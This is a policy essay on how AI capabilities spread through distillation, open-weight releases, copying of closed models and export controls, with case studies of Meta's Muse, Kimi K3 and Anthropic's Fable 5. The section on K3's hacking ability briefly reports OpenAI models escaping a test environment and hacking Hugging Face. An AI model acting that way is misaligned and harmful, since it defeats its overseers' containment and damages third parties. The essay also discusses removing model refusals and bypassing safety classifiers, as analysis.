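Distillation lowers costs further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Ho doubts that the gains are usually so large across a broad range of abilities, and guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A developer that uses distillation still depends on the stronger model's developer for access to that model.

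Starting from a released model is cheaper still. DeepScaleR's developers reported spending about $4,500 to train their small reasoning model, an amount an individual could afford. They started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained and released, and their figure excludes the cost of that earlier training.

Cheaper chips alone give a rough lower limit for the fall in costs. Suppose that nobody shared methods or model outputs, and that followers discovered nothing for themselves. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the developer with $50 million would wait about 21 months to train the $100 million model, and the one with $1 million would wait 11.5 years. In practice, both would wait less time because they could make some discoveries of their own. The richer developer would gain more from this, since it could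 afford far more experiments and would depend less on what others publish.

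## Why American firms release model weights, and when they stop

People who cannot afford to train an advanced model usually get one because a richer company has published the weights. Several American companies have given away models that cost millions of dollars to train. Some were the company's best at the time, but most of the recent releases have been older models or smaller ones built for release.

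### Meta, from LLaMA to Muse

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. This was diversion, since Meta had authorised only the researchers to have the files. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting copies, but by then too many people had the files for the notices to stop the spread.

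Meta then began releasing its models to the public. In July 2023 it offered Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted the licence. Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024, and its largest version, with 405 billion weights, was Meta's best model at the time. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth, which it was still training.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

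Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed when it launched in April 2026. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because Meta offered API access only to selected partners. In August, Zuckerberg promised to release "some" open models again, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The first was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop.

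Meta has now also released the weights of one of its large Muse models. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights and fits in the memory of two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each, so a small business could run it without a data centre. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.2, though Meta gave the open version additional safety training.

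Muse Spark 1.2 launched as a closed model on 5 August (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*), and the public waited 71 days for its weights. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, described it in August as Meta's most advanced model on the market. But in October, three days before releasing Muse Spark 1.2's weights, Meta introduced the more advanced Muse Wonder, whose weights it is keeping private.

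### OpenAI's gpt-oss and xAI's old Groks

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The larger of the two versions could run on a single data-centre chip and came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on the company's tests. It was weaker than o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later. OpenAI said it released gpt-oss to lower barriers for small organisations and poorer countries, and to have people build on American AI.

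Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after launching the model and less than two weeks before announcing its successor. Musk had just sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission, so the release also supported his criticism of OpenAI. In February 2025 Musk said xAI's general policy was to release the weights of each version once the next one was fully out. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of 2024, in August 2025, after launching both Grok 3 and Grok 4.

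| Model | Weights released | Compared with the company's best | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023, to approved researchers | Its best openly described model | Non-commercial research only |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Its best | Commercial use allowed, with restrictions |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Below o3, and two days before GPT-5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | Behind Grok 3 and Grok 4 | No use for training other companies' models |
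| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Much smaller than Muse Spark | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Behind Muse Wonder | Limited commercial terms |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material, with few conditions.

### What the companies gain

Free weights put pressure on rivals' prices. Any cloud company can run an open model and sell access for little more than the cost of computing, so a closed developer cannot charge much more for a model of similar ability. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little when model prices fall. Bernoff argues in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"* that companies behind the leaders always favour openness because it erodes the leaders' advantage, and notes that most analysts rank Meta well behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

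This would explain why Meta shared Llama more freely than it shares Muse. The company now sells API access to its Muse models, so a free copy of its best model would compete with its own product. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. OpenAI released gpt-oss while the company was one of the leaders, perhaps because the model was weaker than its main products and took few customers away from them.

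A company also gains when outside developers build on its model, because they write tools for it, find faults and get used to working with it. According to Nolan, Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry even while rivals earned more by selling access.

Much of this influence now belongs to Chinese developers, whose open models are widely used. Zuckerberg presents Meta's releases as a way to challenge the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States and expects developers in China to use the new model. The Soviet Union similarly supplied rifles to win friends abroad. But someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from Meta, unlike an army with Soviet weapons, which needed Soviet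 ammunition and spare parts.

The American government has encouraged such releases. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as strategically valuable and promised a supportive environment for them, but left the decision to each developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss 13 days after the plan was published, but it had announced in March that an open-weight model was coming, so the plan cannot have prompted that decision. The plan may have reassured companies that the government would not punish them for releasing open models.

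Kitson suggests that European law is another reason, because the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements. The exemption probably matters little for Muse Spark Open. It does not cover models that pose systemic risks, and a licence with commercial restrictions may not count as open source.

### Old models as surplus

Musk's policy of releasing each Grok model after a newer one replaces it looks much like an army selling its old rifles when new ones arrive. The owner has less use for the old stock, so it loses little by parting with it. The comparison fits other releases less well. Meta was still offering closed access to the Muse Spark line when it released Muse Spark Open, and Glimmer and gpt-oss were new models built for release.

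A single decision to release an old model can also supply far more people than any sale of surplus guns, because the model can be copied. An army that sells 10,000 old rifles gives up all of them, and the buyers get only that many. When xAI released Grok 2.5, it kept its own copy and let everyone else make as many as they liked.

An old model can also lose its value to its developer much faster than it loses its usefulness to an attacker. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after its developer trains a better one. The hospital may have fixed the relevant flaws by then, but 71 days is a short time to do that.

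Companies' reasons for holding models back therefore matter. According to Kitson, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not open its most advanced models, for security and performance reasons. If Meta cared only about safety, it would probably withhold any model above some fixed level of danger, however many better models it had, whereas a commercial motive would probably lead it to withhold whichever model was currently its best.

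Meta's recent releases fit the commercial explanation better but don't rule out the other. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the safety thresholds in its own framework, and the 71 days gave it time for further tests and safety training. It has also said that an independent board will approve its criteria for safe releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would improve on its handling of Llama 4, which it released without publishing an assessment against its safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out. A stronger test would be whether Meta permanently withholds an outdated model that fails its thresholds.

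Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure the danger by training the model to be as harmful as it could in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Its researchers concluded that even this version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk and added little to what existing open models could do. This test is more informative than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because users can remove the refusals.

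### Whether anyone enforces the licences

Like Soviet production licences, the Llama licences came with conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released needed separate permission from Meta. The terms of use prohibited military applications, and early versions of the licence barred developers from using Llama's outputs to improve other companies' language models.

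Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and mention allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite the prohibition. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at a military academy, had adapted an early Llama model to process intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

The commercial conditions are easier to enforce. Only a few companies have 700 million users, and all of them have assets that a court could seize. Muse Spark Open's licence lets many developers, but not all, use the model for free. The cloud companies that host it are also few and have assets that a court could seize. These terms can therefore protect some of Meta's revenue, but they will not stop a criminal or a foreign army from using the models.

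An open-weight licence is much harder to enforce than a Soviet rifle licence. Moscow chose each licensee, knew where the factory was and could threaten to withhold other support. Meta does not know who has its weights, since anyone who downloads a copy can pass it on. Soviet conditions failed once licensees stopped depending on Moscow, and most Llama users have never depended on Meta.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is much closer to licensed production. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI and could use its models and products until 2032, though its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end by 2030 at the latest. Microsoft could run the models on its own servers and sell access to them, much as a licensed factory makes and sells a rifle that another company designed.

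These conditions are enforceable because OpenAI knows who its licensee is, both companies are subject to American courts, and each has a lot of money at stake. The agreement also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that Microsoft had some say over what OpenAI could give away. Contracts like this one spread a capability to another very rich company without giving the weights to individuals or armed groups.

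### How long the public would have waited

The release of the first LLaMA probably gave the public a model of its quality a few months sooner than they would otherwise have had one. In May 2023 the training company Mosaic released a model that it said matched the smallest LLaMA and cost about $200,000 to train. Mosaic could read Meta's paper, so the public might have waited longer for a comparable model if Meta had published nothing.

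The largest Llama 3.1 model made a similar difference. Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, which did better on most tests. DeepSeek too had some help, because its earlier models had largely copied Llama's design.

Without gpt-oss, people would have had almost no wait for an open model as capable. When it came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind existing open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its main advantage was needing less computing power. Grok 2.5 was already old when its weights were released, and stronger open models existed.

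Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that does not rule out better Chinese ones. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes open-weight models as a category China currently dominates. If every American company stopped publishing weights, individuals would probably notice little difference as long as Chinese developers continued. A release matters most when nobody else is about to make a similar one, which was true of Meta's releases more often in 2023 and 2024 than it is now.

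### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on open models after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American models at much lower cost. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day (Fortune, 2026), 235 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and more than 270 on 3 August, according to Microsoft.

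The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses. They also think concentrating AI in a few closed models is dangerous, because criminals can breach a closed model, outsiders may not notice when it fails, and everyone who relies on it is affected at once. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but don't think this justifies a ban.

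Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He was concerned that nobody can withdraw released weights or easily monitor their use. He therefore called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

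The main factual disagreement is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg agrees with the letter that it does, arguing that defenders have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same model. This is plausible for large software companies, which can search their own code for flaws and release fixes quickly. It is less convincing for people who are slow to install fixes, since cheap attacks have been built from Firefox's security fixes.

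Biology is a harder case for the signatories. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. Extra computing power would not speed up factories and clinics nearly as much. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it may partly reflect how much skill the work required, and a better model could reduce the skill needed.

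Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten, which all signed the letter, sell access to Muse Spark Open. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown, had not signed at first. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but this required little of them because the letter does not commit anyone to releasing a model.

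Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to offer its shares to the public, so cheap open competitors threaten its business. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety arguments to protect its business. Amodei said he does not support a ban on open-weight models, which counts against the accusation because a ban would have helped Anthropic. But he also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and both would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

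Both sides support rigorous testing and narrow legal measures against the unlawful copying of closed models, but they differ over when a government should step in. The signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for a closed model because its provider can switch it off after the first serious incident, but thousands of people may already have a copy of an open model's weights by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

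Testing before release avoids that problem, but only if somebody can block a model that fails. Amodei's proposal could therefore prevent the release of particular models' weights, though it would not ban open weights in general. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons. Without China's cooperation, an American model that failed would stay private while people downloaded a Chinese one with similar abilities.

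## Kimi K3 and the copying of closed models

Kimi K3 was the Chinese model that worried American officials in July 2026. Its developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing, announced it on 16 July and promised to publish its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) notes that K3 was almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, another very large open model. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

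Moonshot published its own results on 35 tests. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The choice of tests favored K3, since 24 covered vision or agentic work (tasks a model carries out in many steps) and none covered hacking or advanced mathematics. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Moonshot nevertheless admitted that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

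For 11 days K3 was in effect a closed model. Customers could use it on Moonshot's servers, but nobody outside the company had a copy of the weights, and Moonshot could still have decided not to release them.

### The accusation and the release

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He also wrote that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", although the United States bars sales of those chips to Chinese companies. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* points out that Kratsios published no evidence.

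China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that companies in both countries commonly use distillation, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but offered no evidence for that either.

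Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) confirms the release and gives the files' size as 1.56 terabytes. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training software. Moonshot therefore released some of the means of making such a model as well as the model itself.

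K3's weights were not yet public a few days earlier, when The Next Web wrote that sanctions could not ban the model because anyone could already download it. The American government made its threats while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private, but the threats did not stop the release.

### Whether Moonshot copied Claude

The public evidence that K3 learned from Fable in particular is weak. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. The timing also weakens the accusation. Fable 5 launched 37 days before K3 and, by one count, had been generally available for only 15 days. Moonshot must have done most of K3's pre-training before Fable's release, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the later stages.

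Still, 15 days is long enough to collect a lot of answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that when Anthropic launched a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The February report accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

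| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic identified Moonshot from technical details of the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such campaigns were recognizable by their repetition. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of slight variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious.

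These findings are specific, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and uses the report to argue for chip controls. If the report is accurate, Moonshot was copying Claude on a large scale by February, but the report cannot show that K3 learned from Fable, which did not launch until June.

In September Anthropic made a different accusation, that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and had shown the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot declined to comment, according to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot kept some of the exchanges and used Claude's reasoning for training.

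Passing requests on to Claude gives Moonshot no lasting ability, because it stops working when Anthropic closes the accounts. It also makes some tests of Kimi harder to trust. 林 suggests that someone testing the model through Moonshot's own service might unknowingly be testing Claude. A downloaded copy of K3 doesn't pass requests to Claude, so publishing the weights let outsiders check what the model could do by itself.

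Commentators on K3 seemed to disagree partly because some addressed whether distillation had taken place and others how much it mattered. Hamish Low thought it very likely that it had taken place, while Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought it was a factor but not the main one, so they could both be right. Ball's opinion carries some weight because it runs against the interests of OpenAI, which has complained about distillation and would benefit from a crackdown. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

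China's commerce ministry points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, which is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable. But Moonshot could have been copying older Claude models for much longer.

### What distillation transfers

Besides copying a closed model's answers, a developer can use the closed model to grade the answers of the developer's own weaker model, then train the weaker model on those grades. Anthropic says DeepSeek did this.

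The weaker model can learn whatever the answers reveal, such as how to plan a long task, when to use a software tool or how to lay out a proof. It learns little about subjects the developer did not ask about or the stronger model refused to discuss. The developer does not get the stronger model's weights, design or training software, and it still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to start from.

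Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. If each contained 5,000 fragments of text, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total 17 billion fragments, about 0.1 per cent of what DeepSeek-V3 learned from in pre-training. Copied answers on that scale could not have given K3 its general knowledge, but they could have made a large difference in post-training, which uses far less text.

K3's uneven results fit this account. It did very well at designing web pages and writing efficient code for AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak results in hacking. That is plausible, since Anthropic did not include hacking among the abilities it said Moonshot had targeted. But a company that trained its model without copying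 anyone, and concentrated on what its customers wanted, might get equally uneven results.

In distillation, as in the unlicensed production of rifles, a manufacturer uses someone else's product to make its own without permission. But the copier has less to work with, because Zastava's engineers could take a Soviet rifle apart and measure it, while a company that distils Claude can study only the text Claude writes, not the model itself.

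Copying a closed model also requires continuing access. Zastava could work from a single secret purchase of 2,000 rifles, but a developer that wants to keep up with Claude needs new answers from it each time it improves. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies buy it from resellers, a form of diversion. Anthropic can close the resellers' accounts, whereas Moscow had no such power over a factory it had already handed over. But the resellers open new accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once.

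Some distillation has the owner's permission. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows other developers to train their models on its outputs. Kratsios called distillation legitimate when developers use it to make smaller and more efficient models, and objected only to large-scale, covert copying.

### How far behind K3 was

Estimates of K3's lag range from about six weeks to more than five months. The main reason is that they use different tests.

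Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It gives each model an ability (c) and each test a difficulty (d) and a slope (s), which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. It then looks for the values that best fit the actual scores, using a formula of this kind:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. This method accounts for each test's difficulty and can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, which corresponded to a gap of about 7 points on this index. By May 2026, it had reported an average lag of four months for that year, which corresponded to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

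Artificial Analysis instead chooses how much each test counts towards its Intelligence Index. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the total, and K3 is good at both. Artificial Analysis has a separate Progress Index for comparing models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used that index to measure the lag in days.

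| Index | When the count stops | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Announcement of K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Release of K3's weights | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score) | Announcement of K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The first and third figures come from scaling01, and the second comes from Raschka. Raschka's 95 days include the 11 days Moonshot took to publish the weights after announcing the model.

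The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it had matched, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed. An open model's lag is therefore smallest on release day, and an average is higher because it includes the weeks when open models fall further behind.

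Tests that developers can see in advance make the lag look shorter. The forum post compared public and private tests, 17 in all, using about 110 data points. For each test, it took a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open one to reach each score. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

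The difference probably arises because developers train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not. But some of it may come from how people run the private tests. To keep the questions secret, testers often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and a badly configured copy can score lower than it should.

Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. The forum post found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, with DeepSeek-V3, and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The smallest lag in the first analysis comes only about a month after the largest in the second, so a single release can strongly affect the apparent trend.

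The choice of tests matters even more when comparing AI over several years. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each test belongs to a particular era of AI, so using the same tests throughout gives misleading results.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long a person would need. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months. The length of task that the best closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

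All of these figures measure the lag from the public launch of a closed model. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The lag would be longer if counted from the first private use, but developers rarely disclose that date.

None of the figures shows how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December, about eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot may have done so slightly sooner. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, by 4 November, seven months after the announcement. The forecast used a different index, however.

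### What K3 can do for a hacker

Four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 two main tests. In the first, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

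| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws used to take full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at it, and clearly worse than the best closed models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the most reliable closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

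The comparison probably overstates how much more an ordinary criminal could do with the American models than with K3. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public has to use those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Weak safeguards can help defenders too. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

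Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the general improvement between the two models raised the score about six times as much as the removal lowered it. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material, though this takes more effort than disabling a refusal.

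### Who can run it

K3 is free to download but expensive to run. Its weights are too large to fit in the memory of three Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 20 of these chips just to hold the weights. At the April 2026 price of $2.49 an hour per chip, renting 20 costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day. A company or a criminal gang could afford that, and some individuals could for a short time, but they would also need to know how to set it up.

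Most people would find it easier to pay a company to run K3 than to run it themselves. On release day, seven companies offered it through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Most charged $3 per million fragments of text sent to the model and $15 per million it produced. Customers cut off by one company can move to another, which would be impossible if only its developer ran the model.

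Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with it if their revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Like Meta's commercial terms, this requirement mainly protects the developer's income.

### Cost, copying, chips and the decision to publish

Falling costs help explain how a company with much less computing power than OpenAI could build a model like K3. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. But Moonshot was still a major company, seeking investment at a valuation of up to $50 billion in July 2026, and few others could have paid to build K3.

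Copying may have let Moonshot release K3 some months earlier. Ho guessed that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If distillation saved Moonshot two-thirds of the compute and training costs fall tenfold a year, a company on the same budget would have taken about six months (ln 3 / ln 10 years) longer without it. Moonshot could have shortened that delay by spending more. If Ball and Lambert are right, distillation saved less compute than this.

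The chips' contribution is harder to estimate. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the GB300s in Thailand for training, and didn't say how much of K3's training ran on them. Anthropic argues that copying needs advanced chips too, so a shortage would limit both routes.

These three inputs affected when Moonshot could build K3, but its decision to publish the model determined when everyone else could use it. If Moonshot had not published K3, individuals would still have had GLM-5.2 and probably would not have waited long for something as good as K3. GLM-5.3, which can do much of the same programming work, was available by October. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Assuming that Amazon did not rely on K3 to build Ergo, the wait would probably have been about four months at most.

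The wait would have been so short only because other companies were also publishing their weights. Chinese companies do this partly to win users abroad. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on open-weight models. If it had stopped Chinese releases altogether, people outside China would still have had American open-weight models. In December Raschka found that the best American one was about three months behind the best Chinese one. But American companies might publish less if they had no Chinese competitors.

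## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Moonshot gave away K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to organisations it had chosen. In June the American government went further and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both decisions were attempts to slow the spread of hacking ability by restricting access to the models, and enough has happened since to estimate how long they delayed it.

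### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Mythos Preview could find software flaws and build working attacks from them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching it.

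Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

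Glasswing looks a little like patron supply, since Anthropic chose the recipients and paid much of the cost. But the recipients got API access rather than weights, so Anthropic could cut off anyone who misused the model, a power the CIA lacked over the rebels who received its Stingers.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Mozilla's experience suggests that it does. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder the second time. Schneier's case is stronger for simple flaws, since much weaker models can find those too, a fact that mattered in June.

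### The order and the switch-off

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of this class in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like a harmful hacking task. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

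Anthropic also limited Fable 5 in other fields. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company diverted some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model, at first without telling the user. Anthropic gave national security as part of the reason.

The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept selling its older models.

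The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they now need to check the nationality of people who use their AI.

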